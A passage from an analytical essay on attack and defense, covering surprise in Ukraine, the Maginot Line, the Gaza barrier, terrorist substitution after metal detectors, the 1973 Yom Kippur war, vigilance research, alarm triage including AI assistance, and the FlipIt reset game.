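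He tested the theory on battles where it and the usual explanations predicted different outcomes. In March 1918, the Germans broke through the British lines in France with hardly any tanks, in a war whose weapons supposedly favored defense. Their infantry used the new methods, and many of the British defenders were crowded too far forward. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen in Normandy with over a thousand tanks, a large advantage in numbers and enormous air support, but failed to break through. Their tanks had pushed ahead of their infantry, and the Germans had prepared a deep defense.

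Biddle's theory would explain why tests of the 3:1 rule give such mixed results, since three times as many soldiers help little if they advance in the open. But skill is hard to measure before a battle, and analysts can be tempted to infer it from the result. The Dupuy Institute reports that Biddle himself has said predictions based on how armies use their forces have a poor record.

### Surprise in Ukraine

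For weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the American government warned publicly that an invasion was imminent. Ukraine's leaders played down the danger in public, for the kind of reason Betts described. President Volodymyr Zelensky later told the Washington Post that alarming the population would have cost the economy $7 billion a month.

Russia still surprised Ukraine with the location of its main attack. In a 2022 study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research organization, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues found that Ukraine had expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region. As a result, Russian forces north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one.

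Russia still failed to take Kyiv. Its commanders had kept the plan secret, which gave Russia its advantage in numbers, but many units learned only about a day in advance that they were going to war. The troops had not prepared to fight and moved in long columns along the roads, so they could not use that advantage. The warnings helped Ukraine too, because it moved many of its aircraft and air defenses shortly before the first missiles struck. By early April, Russia had withdrawn from all of northern Ukraine. In the south, where its troops met less resistance, it had captured the city of Kherson within a week of invading.

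Ukraine then surprised Russia. In the summer of 2022, its leaders talked openly about retaking Kherson, and Russia moved some of its best troops there. In September, Ukraine attacked in the northeast, near Kharkiv, where the Russian line was now thin, and recaptured thousands of square kilometers in about a week. But when it launched its main offensive in the south in June 2023, Russia had spent months preparing for an attack there, and Ukraine advanced only about 17 kilometers in five months. Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that this fit an old pattern, in which attackers broke through shallow defenses and failed against deep ones. He also wrote that both sides were losing soldiers and tanks at rates similar to those of the world wars.

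Ukraine surprised Russia again in August 2024, when it invaded the Russian region of Kursk. Ukrainian commanders had told few people about the plan, and the Russian border guards and conscripts were not ready. Within a month Ukraine claimed to hold about 1,300 square kilometers. But Russia continued its advance in the Donbas. It also brought North Korean soldiers to help in Kursk, and by the end of April 2025 it had retaken nearly all the territory. The invasion improved Ukrainian morale and embarrassed Russia, but Ukraine lost experienced troops and equipment that it needed elsewhere.

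Small drones have since made surprise on the ground harder. Both armies watch a strip many kilometers deep on each side of the front and can attack almost any vehicle that enters it. An army that gathers tanks for a breakthrough therefore risks losing them before the attack begins. In 1969 Whaley predicted that surveillance would improve faster than secrecy, so attackers would come to depend more on deception.

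Drones have also helped attackers. In early 2025, Russian drones guided through fiber-optic cables, which cannot be jammed, hit vehicles on the main supply road into Kursk and helped make the Ukrainian position there impossible to hold. Drones force front-line defenders to stay hidden and few in number, which leaves gaps between their positions. Russian soldiers began to slip through these gaps in twos and threes, on foot or by motorcycle, often in fog that blinded the drones. Near the town of Dobropillia in August 2025, they got more than ten kilometers behind the line before Ukrainian reserves stopped them. Small groups can take ground this way but struggle to exploit it, because the vehicles that would have to follow them are easy targets.

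Away from the front, drones have given attackers more choice about where to strike. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks it had secretly brought near air bases deep inside Russia, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. The operation took about eighteen months to prepare. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20, of which perhaps ten were destroyed. Even the lower number was a serious loss, since Russia no longer builds the types of bomber hit. Yet Russia continued to bomb Ukrainian cities heavily that summer, and the front did not move in Ukraine's favor.

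In December 2025, Russia claimed to have captured the eastern Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk after trying for more than a year. It took roughly 5,000 square kilometers in 2025, less than 1% of Ukraine, and held about a fifth of the country at the end of the year. The British defense ministry put Russia's losses for the year at about 400,000 killed and wounded, or some 80 for every square kilometer gained. Britain supports Ukraine, so its estimate may be too high, but even half that number would be very heavy losses for an army that had the initiative along most of the front.

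## Choosing where to strike: fortified lines, bypass and substitution

In Ukraine, both armies have gained the most ground where the other side's line was thinly held and the least where it was well prepared. Fortifying one place therefore makes every other place relatively more attractive, and an attacker with the initiative can strike one of those instead.

Suppose an attacker can reach its target by three routes. Route A would cost it $4 billion, route B $6 billion and route C $9 billion. If the defender builds a wall that raises the cost of route A to $20 billion, the attacker takes route B instead. The wall adds $16 billion to the cost of route A but only $2 billion to what the attacker spends. However strong the wall is, it can't add more than the difference between route A's original cost and the cost of the next-cheapest route.

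If the target is worth only 5 to the attacker, the extra 2 is still enough to stop the attack. But the gain can be negative if the wall turns the attacker toward another target where an attack does more harm. A wall's value therefore depends mostly on the places the defender left without one.

### The Maginot Line

France built the Maginot Line mostly between 1930 and 1936, with its strongest forts along the German border in Alsace and Lorraine. France had about 40 million people to Germany's nearly 70 million, and few French children had been born during the First World War, so the army expected a shortage of conscripts in the late 1930s. The line let fewer soldiers hold the border. It also protected the mines and steelworks of Lorraine during the two or three weeks that France needed to mobilize.

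French planners expected a German army that could not cross the fortified Franco-German border to come through Belgium, as it had in 1914. They preferred this because the fighting would take place outside France and probably bring in Britain. When Germany attacked, the best French and British divisions were to drive into Belgium and meet the Germans there. The Maginot Line would block the direct route into France, and the mobile armies would inflict heavy losses on an attack through Belgium.

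The first German plan put the main effort in Belgium north of the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in southern Belgium and Luxembourg. During the winter of 1939–40, partly at the urging of General Erich von Manstein, the Germans changed the plan to send seven of their ten armored divisions through the Ardennes (route C) instead. The roads there were few and narrow, and the leading armored group alone had about 41,000 vehicles. They jammed for long distances and would have been easy targets from the air.

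Marshal Pétain told French senators in 1934 that the Ardennes were impassable if France made special preparations there. A French map exercise in 1938 suggested that German troops could reach the river Meuse through the forest in about sixty hours. The army's commander, Maurice Gamelin, still counted on the Germans needing many more days to bring up artillery before they could cross the river. In May 1940 they reached it in about two and a half days and crossed the next day, using dive bombers to make up for missing artillery. At Sedan, the most important crossing point, many defenders were older reservists with few antitank weapons.

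The French had no reserve that could repair the damage. Gamelin had kept the Seventh Army, which included some of his best mobile units, behind the middle of the front, but he then assigned it to rush to the Netherlands. Churchill recalled asking him on 16 May where the strategic reserve was and being told there was none. South of Sedan, a French general had an armored division available for a counterattack on 14 May but spread its tanks along the front to block roads.

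Most historians of the campaign conclude that the line served its purpose. The Germans took one small fort at its western end in May, and they broke through in June only after France had withdrawn many of the troops between the forts. Most of the large forts were still holding out at the armistice. Robert Doughty's *The Breaking Point* (1990) attributes much of the defeat at Sedan to slow French command, and Ernest May's *Strange Victory* (2000) stresses that Allied commanders did not notice or allow for the change in the German plan.

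The Maginot Line was still partly to blame. It was supposed to free troops for use elsewhere, but France kept far more divisions on and behind it than the nineteen Germany left opposite. If the Allies had held a reserve in the middle instead of committing it to one route, it could have gone to either Belgium or the Ardennes, making both routes harder for Germany.

### Clausewitz on attackers who pass by

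Clausewitz knew that in the settled parts of Europe there was always a road to the left or right of any position, but he thought this helped the attacker less than it seemed to. An invader has a reason to prefer one direction, usually because it leads to the most valuable objective, and leaving that road "costs a sacrifice," in the old English translation of *On War*. A defender who has chosen its position well can therefore be almost sure that the enemy will come to it. This is the argument about the next-best route, with the added assumption that this route is usually a good deal worse. In 1940 the next-best route was worse, but not by enough to deter the attacker from taking it.

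If the enemy passes by anyway, Clausewitz lists five responses. The defender can split its army to catch the enemy, hurry across to get in front, attack the enemy's flank, cut the enemy's supply line, or invade the enemy's country in return. Clausewitz prefers an attack on the flank with the whole army. An invader passing an undefeated army wants to keep moving but has to be ready to turn and fight at any moment, and can't prepare properly for both. The defender knows the country and chooses the time, whereas an army that splits up or hurries to get in front lets the enemy decide where it goes.

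He admits that military history contains hardly any examples. He explains this by saying that defenders have rarely had the nerve to wait and attackers have rarely dared to pass. Both claims could be true, but the explanation also makes his advice impossible to test.

A flank position is one that a defender holds even after the enemy has passed it, in order to threaten the enemy's supplies and retreat. Fortresses work in a similar way, because an invader who goes around one has to leave troops behind to stop the garrison from raiding supply convoys. In *On War*, Clausewitz compares a strong flank position to a finger on the long lever of a horse's bit, since a small force can stop a much larger one. He recommends it against a cautious opponent but calls it extremely hazardous against a bold one, who may cut off the defender's own retreat. His example is the Prussian army that waited beside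 Napoleon's line of advance in 1806. Napoleon turned and destroyed it, although Clausewitz thought a more resolute commander could have brought 80,000 men against the 60,000 who crossed the river Saale to attack.

Threatening a supply line also takes time to have any effect. Clausewitz says it will usually fail against an attacker set on a quick decision, because the attacker strikes before shortages set in. In 1940 German tanks reached the English Channel ten days after the invasion began. Their long open flank worried the German command, which halted the leading tanks on 17 May for fear of an attack from the south. But the attacks that came were small. Colonel Charles de Gaulle struck that day with an incomplete armored division, and the British attacked near Arras four days later with two tank battalions.

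A bypassed garrison also stops being a threat if it cannot leave its fortress. In the Pacific war, the Allies decided in 1943 not to assault Rabaul, a Japanese base in New Guinea with a garrison of roughly 100,000. Once they had driven off its aircraft and ships, the garrison could do little to the forces that had gone past it, and it stayed there until Japan surrendered.

Some attackers, like the Brighton bombers or a raiding party that plans to return the same day, have no supply line to cut. They may still need a way back, but a defender can threaten their retreat only with troops close enough to do so within hours.

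### The Gaza barrier

Israel completed a barrier around the Gaza Strip in 2021, after Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, had repeatedly used tunnels to get into Israel. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*, the barrier cost $1.1 billion and combined a steel fence about twenty feet high with radar, cameras, sensors and remote-controlled weapons. It was meant mainly to stop the tunnels and included an underground wall with sensors. The German broadcaster DW reports that after an eleven-day war with Hamas in May 2021, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) concluded that the underground part had reduced infiltration to a minimum.

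On 7 October 2023 Hamas went through and over Israel's border fence with Gaza. Drones knocked out cameras and weapons, tractors tore holes in the steel, and some attackers flew over on gliders. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* lists the IDF's findings that some 5,500 attackers came through 114 breaches, under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. They killed about 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostages. Egyptian troops had also used simple tools to breach an Israeli line in 1973, when they cut through the sand ramparts of the Bar Lev Line on the Suez Canal with water pumps.

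The barrier did make attacking harder. Hamas had been planning since 2016 or 2017, depending on the account, and it needed thousands of men to attack in many places at once. But Israel had not prepared for an attack along the whole border. Accounts differ on what it had expected. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that IDF investigators found the regional command's worst case had been about 70 attackers at two places. DW cites an official who said that planners had considered an invasion at up to eight points, while Hamas had more than 60 routes.

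According to the Ynet report, commanders also stationed fewer troops behind the barrier because they trusted it. Moving soldiers away from a wall is sensible if they form a reserve that can reach any breach in time, but on 7 October they could not. At the Paga outpost near Kibbutz Be'eri, 60 to 80 attackers arrived in several waves, starting soon after the first rockets at 6:29 a.m. JNS's *IDF probe* puts the arrival of the first substantial relief force between 4:20 and 4:50 p.m., after the attackers had left. For most of the day, Hamas could take hostages back to Gaza through the holes in the fence.

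The troops at Paga had trained mainly for disturbances along the fence, and the barrier's cameras and sensors were vulnerable to attack. Ynet's *IDF probe* adds that Hamas began by hitting the sector's intelligence-gathering systems, so the small garrison lost much of the warning and coordination it depended on.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the army's own investigations. Ynet reports that a committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of them and found long-standing failures in several branches. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports that on the third anniversary Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry, and that critics of the government feared evidence would be lost. The numbers of attackers and breaches are unlikely to change much. It is harder to judge how far the barrier caused the complacency,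 because the IDF also believed that Hamas did not want a war and might have thinned its troops for that reason alone.

### Metal detectors and embassies

A single case can't show how often attackers who meet a barrier turn to something else. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the American economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler tried to measure this with quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They reasoned that terrorist groups economize on scarce resources much as businesses do, as Enders later put it in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*. If one kind of attack starts to require more resources, they will switch to similar kinds.

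Airports in the United States introduced metal detectors in January 1973, and others soon followed. Enders and Sandler estimated how each kind of attack changed afterward, while allowing for the influence of earlier quarters. A simplified version of their method, with only two kinds of attack, looks like this:

H(t) = a + b × H(t−1) + c × K(t−1) + d × D(t) + error

H is the number of hijackings in a quarter, and K is the number of other hostage-takings. D is 0 before the metal detectors and 1 afterward, so d is the immediate change in hijackings. K has its own equation of the same form. If d is negative for hijackings and positive for other hostage-takings, terrorists may have switched from one to the other. The eventual change can be larger than d, because the number of hijackings in one quarter depends partly on the number in the quarter before. With b = 0.5, c = 0 and d = −5, hijackings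 fall by 5 at first and eventually by 5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 10.

Sandler (2003) reports in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage-takings away from aircraft and 7 more assassinations. Together, these changes amount to about five more attacks per quarter. Another analysis he cites put the fall in hijackings at almost 11 per quarter, from an average of just over 16, so the exact numbers depend on the model.

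After the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three. But assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the protected buildings increased. Sandler considered these attacks more harmful to society than the ones the fortifications had prevented, which would mean the fortifications left the defender worse off. Attackers also found ways to keep using their old methods despite security measures, such as carrying plastic guns or bottles of flammable liquid through metal detectors.

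Timing is the main weakness of this evidence. Kidnapping and assassination became more common among militant groups in the 1970s for many reasons, and any increase after January 1973 looks like substitution in a model with a switch at that date. Many hijackers before 1973 also wanted to get to Cuba, and they seem very unlikely to have taken up assassination instead. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which probably accounts for some of the fall in hijackings.

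Some kinds of attack fell together. Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors were associated with fewer incidents involving diplomats as well as fewer hijackings. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits, in which a measure also reduces crimes it wasn't aimed at.

Later work has made substitution look less regular. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programs, summarizes a 2006 review that combined five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period and other attacks rose by about 6.8, while the combined change in all attacks was not statistically significant. The five studies are not fully independent evidence, because four of them used data from the same two decades.

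A better test would follow the same groups before and after the change. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) did this for terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airports had metal detectors. It found that some kinds of attack, targets and weapons became more common and others less so. Hsu's earlier thesis, *Unstoppable?* (2011), studied three protective measures and found no displacement in most cases.

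Attacks can also move from one country to another. Sandler notes that none of the 200 international terrorist attacks on American interests in 2000 took place on American soil, which could mean that security at home had pushed attacks abroad. If so, attacks on Americans overseas should have risen after the United States greatly increased its security in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. But Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, found in data from 1994 to 2013 that attacks on American targets fell both at home and abroad. They explain that most anti-American groups were fighting local enemies and had never been able to strike in the United States, so better American security hardly affected their plans. The United States was also hunting al-Qaeda in those years, so protective measures do not explain all of the decline.

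These results fit the simple arithmetic fairly well: an attacker switches when another route of similar cost and value is within reach. In 2003, according to a research summary by START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, strong defenses at the American embassy in Turkey led an al-Qaeda cell to attack a less protected British consulate instead. A group without the skills or people for a different kind of attack may do less. Sandler concludes that reducing terrorists' resources is especially effective, because a group with less money and fewer members has to cut back on every kind of attack.

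### Steering the attacker

A defender who can predict the switch can also use it. US Army doctrine distinguishes obstacles meant to block an attacker from those meant to turn it toward ground the defender has chosen. The Maginot Line was a turning obstacle on a national scale, and it did turn the Germans away from Lorraine.

In the example with three routes, closing route A sends the attacker to route B at a cost of 6. If the defender then puts its army on route B and raises the cost there to 12, a well-informed attacker moves to route C at a cost of 9. The attacker faces the full cost of 12 only if it doesn't know about the army on route B, or if route C costs more than 12. Otherwise the defender gains only the cost that the best unprepared route adds. Defenders also need to guard their obstacles, because attackers can clear a minefield or cut a fence if nobody shoots at them.

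Russia met these conditions in southern Ukraine in June 2023. Its minefields were so deep that Ukrainian vehicles had to advance in single file along narrow lanes behind mine-clearing equipment. When Russian fire stopped the vehicles in front, those behind could not drive around them without hitting mines. Ukraine had chosen the sector, but the Russian minefields largely determined where its vehicles could go within it.

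Police can also fortify an area by controlling traffic. After the IRA exploded a large truck bomb in the City of London, the financial district, in April 1993, the authorities closed many of the streets leading into it and put checkpoints on the rest. The IRA's next large bomb in London killed two people in February 1996 in Docklands, a newer business district a few kilometers to the east and outside the cordon. The cordon may have influenced the choice of target, but the IRA had already tried to bomb Docklands in November 1992, before the checkpoints existed.

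## Choosing when to strike and the cost of staying alert

The police checkpoints around the City of London needed officers every day, but the IRA had to be ready only on the day it picked. A side that controls the timing can prepare once, for a known date, while its opponent has to stay ready for as long as the threat lasts.

Suppose preparing a raid costs $30 million and the extra troops needed to stop it cost $1 million a day. A defender who knew the date would spend $1 million, but one who knows only that the raid will come sometime this year has to spend $365 million to be ready every day, about twelve times what the attacker spends.

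The attacker can also wait for a day when success is worth more. Lohn mentions shutting down an electric grid in winter, or breaking into computers just after someone publishes a new vulnerability. But a cyberattack that supports an invasion has to happen on the army's timetable.

Most defenders keep a small force on duty and call up the rest when they see signs of an attack. This costs far less than full readiness, but the defense then depends on those signs, which an attacker can hide or fake.

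### The war of October 1973

Israel defended the Suez Canal this way after it captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967. On the day Egypt attacked, about 450 soldiers held the forts of the Bar Lev Line along the canal, with fewer than 300 tanks behind them. Most of the army were reservists who needed days to reach the front in strength, so the plan assumed at least 48 hours' warning, which military intelligence had promised.

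Egypt practiced for the crossing in plain view. It repeatedly moved troops up to the canal and back, and its chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, later wrote that it had called up and released reservists 22 times in 1973 before the war. In the spring, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought this very unlikely. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, nonetheless raised the alert, called up some reservists and sped up the formation of new units. Published estimates of the cost range from about $10 million to $35 million. No attack came, which made Zeira look right and Elazar look alarmist. Historians disagree about whether Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had been bluffing or had postponed the war.

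Egypt announced another exercise for the first week of October. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan had secretly told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack. In reports on 1 and 3 October, a junior Israeli intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass them on. On 4 October, the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. Aerial photographs taken that day showed an unprecedented number of guns along the canal, as well as bridging equipment.

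Zeira explained these signs away because he was confident that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could hit Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Sadat had stopped making war conditional on those weapons in late 1972, when he settled on a limited war to seize a strip of the Sinai and force negotiations. On 5 October, Zeira still called war improbable. Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert but did not call up the reserves.

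Early the next morning, Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Nasser who was spying for Israel, warned that the war would start at sunset that day. It started at two in the afternoon, a compromise between Egypt, which had wanted to attack late in the day with the sun in the Israelis' eyes, and Syria, which was attacking from the other side and had wanted dawn for the same reason. The planners had also looked for a night with enough moonlight to build bridges by. The attack fell on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, when Israeli radio was silent. The holiday may have helped Israel, because reservists were easy to find at home or in synagogue and the roads were empty.

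Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal in rubber boats while engineers washed gaps in the sand rampart. By the next morning, according to Shazly, Egypt had about 90,000 men and 850 tanks on the east bank and had lost 280 dead. Israel had lost more than half of its tanks in the Sinai, and its first large counterattack there failed on 8 October.

Israel recovered within three weeks. It first sent reserves to the Golan Heights, where the Syrians were close to Israeli towns, and by 10 October it had driven them back to the prewar line. On 14 October, Egyptian armor advanced beyond the cover of its antiaircraft missiles and lost about 200 vehicles. Two nights later, Israeli troops crossed the canal between two Egyptian armies, and by the final ceasefire they had surrounded one of them. The Sinai desert had given Israel room to absorb the first blow, which fits Clausewitz's view that time favors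 the defender. But more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died. Although the surprise attack did not win the war for Egypt, it helped Sadat get the negotiations he wanted, and Egypt regained the Sinai through the peace treaty of 1979.

Elazar's decision in May looks better if one compares costs as well as probabilities. Suppose that a mobilization costs $20 million and that an attack does $2 billion more damage if it finds the army unprepared. Mobilizing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. Twenty false alarms would cost $400 million, much less than one surprise. So Israel would have been wrong to wait on 5 October even if Zeira was right to call war improbable.

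These sums leave out one of Egypt's advantages, a large standing army near the canal, which meant that an exercise disrupted its economy less than a mobilization disrupted Israel's. If an attacker can stage an alarming exercise for $5 million and the defender answers each one with a $20 million mobilization, the attacker can wear the defender down without fighting. Sooner or later the defender will stop responding, and Whaley's cases suggest that surprise is easier to achieve after a false alarm.

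### Watching for something rare

Israeli intelligence noticed the signs of war and misread them. In other kinds of watching, people miss the signs altogether.

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted for German submarines by watching radar screens for hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews and similar teams, reports that they missed more submarines the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his best-known experiments in 1948. In his "clock test," observers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps for up to two hours and had to report the occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

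Other laboratories have found the same pattern many times. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, includes results from three laboratories where observers saw about thirty signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from roughly 70% to just over 50% in the other two. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

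Psychologists still disagree about what gets worse during a long watch. Watchers may lose some of their ability to tell a signal from the background, or they may become more reluctant to report anything they are unsure about. A supervisor can counter reluctance by encouraging doubtful reports and accepting more false alarms, but a watcher who no longer perceives the signal has to be relieved. Reviewers in the 1970s mostly attributed the decline to reluctance. Judi See and colleagues' 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that the ability to detect the signal had declined in most experiments. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most recent work points back to reluctance, combined with moments when attention lapses completely.

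People are more likely to miss rare signals, even without a long watch. In a 1969 experiment, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%, and people detected a smaller fraction of those rows when they were rarer.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found a larger effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People stop searching sooner when they have learned that there is almost never anything to find.

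Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff qualified this result in 2007. When they let searchers correct their previous answer, the extra misses largely disappeared, which suggested that people had often seen the target but pressed the wrong button out of habit. Wolfe's group replied that the effect persisted in harder searches, where people had not seen the target at all, and also found it in newly trained airport screeners. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) then slipped 100 test cases, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half of the images showed cancer.

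Defenders can make rare signals more frequent by adding fake ones. Some airport scanners do this by adding images of weapons to scans of passengers' bags. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews experiments that support the practice. People who trained on frequent signals did better afterward, even when the signals became rare. However, screeners then spend part of their time on fake threats.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

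Rare attacks are a problem for automated monitoring too, even though machines don't get bored. Suppose a company's monitoring software checks one million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones. This produces 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If there is one real attack a year and the software always flags it, only 1 in 36,501 alarms is real.

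The software correctly ignores 99.99% of harmless events, yet more than 99.99% of its alarms are false. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, 100 alarms take almost 17 hours, a full day's work for two people. For half of the alarms to be real, the software could wrongly flag only one in 365 million harmless events. The Swedish computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection around 2000, and the problem persists. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, most of the alerts that network security analysts review are false positives.

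AI can help by investigating every alarm before a person sees it, examining the 100th alarm of the night as carefully as the first. Suppose there are 100 false alarms a day and one real attack a year, and an AI system dismisses 99% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones. An analyst then has one false alarm a day to examine carefully, but there is a 5% chance that the system discards the year's only attack.

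In the 2025 paper *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, James Bono, Beibei Cheng and Joaquin Lozano of Microsoft tested an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They also didn't simply accept the agent's judgment when it called an email malicious. But Microsoft sells the agent, and because a trial needs plenty of malicious emails to measure anything, we can't infer from the results how well people check an AI system's work when only one alarm in thousands is real.

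Analysts may also be unwilling to delegate the decision. Ronal Singh and colleagues, in *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), studied 3,090 questions that 45 security analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of technical data and seldom asked it for a verdict.

The 5% of real attacks that the AI system dismisses may also not be random. An attacker who can obtain a copy of the system can keep changing the attack until the copy ignores it. Every company that uses the same software can miss the same attack, whereas tired guards miss different things at different times. Someone also has to act on a correct alarm, and Lohn points out that analysts may need approval before they wipe a compromised device. On 5 October 1973, Israel's intelligence service needed a commander who would call up the reserves on doubtful evidence more than it needed faster analysis.

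### Resetting without an alarm

A defender can also act on a schedule, without waiting for an alarm. A company that changes its passwords every month locks out anyone who has stolen one, even if it never learns about the theft. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) modeled this as a game in *FlipIt* to work out how often a defender should act.

Two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take it at any time by paying a fixed cost, and whoever moved last controls it. The attacker moves by breaking in, and the defender moves by resetting it. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who had control only by moving again. Each tries to maximize its share of time in control minus its cost of moving.

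Suppose the defender resets every D days. The attacker breaks in every A days, where A is at least as long as D, and doesn't know when the resets happen. The chance of a break-in between two resets is D/A. A break-in is equally likely to fall anywhere in that interval, so the attacker keeps control for D/2 days on average before the next reset. If each break-in costs the attacker as much as k days of control are worth, then:

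Attacker's share of time = (D/A) × (D/2) ÷ D = D/(2A)

Attacker's net gain per day = D/(2A) − k/A = (D/2 − k)/A

When D is less than 2k, each break-in costs the attacker more than the control it brings, so the attacker does best by giving up. Breaking in more often than the defender resets doesn't help, because many of the extra break-ins retake something the attacker already controls.

Suppose k = 1 day, so a break-in is worthwhile only if it brings more than one day of control. If the defender resets every ten days, each break-in brings five days of control on average. An attacker who breaks in every 20 days then has control 25% of the time, or a net gain of 20% after subtracting one day per break-in. If the defender resets every day and a half, a break-in brings only 18 hours of control on average, so the attacker gives up.

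How often a defender can reset depends on what each reset costs. If a reset costs the equivalent of 0.1 days of control, resetting every two days uses up 5% of the resource's value. If it costs three days, resetting that often costs more than the resource is worth. Van Dijk and colleagues show that when both players move at regular intervals, the one with the higher cost per move gains nothing in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own rate alone. They therefore recommend lowering the cost of resets, for example by running services on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that an operator can quickly rebuild from a clean copy. Users also limit how often a defender can reset, because they tolerate only so many restarts.

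An attacker who learns the schedule does much better. It can break in right after each reset and keep control for nearly the whole D days, so its net gain becomes (D − k)/D, and it gives up only if D is less than k. With k = 1, resetting every day and a half no longer deters the attacker, whose net gain is now one third. The defender would have to reset more than once a day. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) extends the regular game to include insiders, who could be one source of information about the schedule.

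If the defender resets at random, with the same chance in every hour, knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. Suppose resets come every five days on average and k is 1. An attacker who knows a regular five-day schedule has control nearly all the time, but against random resets its best plan gives it control about 68% of the time. Even with random timing, the defender has to reset at least once every k days on average to make the attacker give up, because the average wait from any moment until the next reset equals the average time between resets.

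In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, the defender's net gain rose by 15% to 140%, depending on the costs, when the defender waited a fixed time after each reset before the random timing began.

FlipIt fits an intruder who wants to keep reading a company's mail, but not one who needs only to copy a single file. The basic game also assumes that every reset works. But repairing a known flaw doesn't remove an intruder who came in through an unknown one, although reinstalling the whole system may.

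### What waiting costs the attacker

Waiting is also risky for the attacker. Each day gives someone another chance to leak the plan, notice the preparations or change the defenses, and software makers may repair the flaw that a cyberattack depends on. Sadat kept his plan from most of his army, but he had to coordinate the date with Syria and tell the Soviet Union that war was coming, and the Soviets then evacuated their families. Marwan's warning came too late for a full mobilization, but it let Israel start one several hours before the attack.

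Attackers in computer networks must also choose when to strike. Lohn explains that states break into foreign infrastructure in peacetime because a cyber operation can take months to prepare. They then have to stay hidden until they need the access, and may put off the later stages so that defenders can't observe their methods and adapt. Keeping a plan secret from one's own side can leave hackers too little time to prepare, which Lohn cites as a suggested reason why Russian hackers achieved less than expected in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

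How long an attacker should wait depends on the risk of discovery. If a plan has a 1% chance of discovery each day, it has a 74% chance of staying secret for 30 days. Waiting a month for a better opportunity makes sense only if that opportunity is worth at least 35% more than attacking now. If the defender can raise the daily chance of discovery to 3%, by searching at random times or paying informers, the plan has only a 40% chance of staying secret for the month, and the later attack has to be worth two and a half times as much as attacking now.

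## One success or many steps: how an attack can fail

Each day an attacker waits gives defenders another chance to discover the attack, and so does each step of carrying it out. A hacker who has fooled one employee with a forged email usually still has to find the right files, get access to them and copy them out of the company's network without anyone noticing.

Computer-security specialists have used this to reverse the IRA's claim. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, accepted that an intruder often needs to break into only one computer to endanger a whole organization. But he pointed out that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start responding, which he called the intruder's dilemma. An intruder who takes over more computers leaves more signs, so large break-ins are harder to hide.

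In *Five Lies and a Truth*, Bianco (2022) called the same idea the "attacker's dilemma": attackers have to get everything right from beginning to end, while defenders need to detect them only once. In *C2*, a message to a security mailing list, Guido (2014) had already used the name for a different problem: attackers lack the resources to prepare every possible method, so they have to choose the few that work against the most targets.

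### The kill chain

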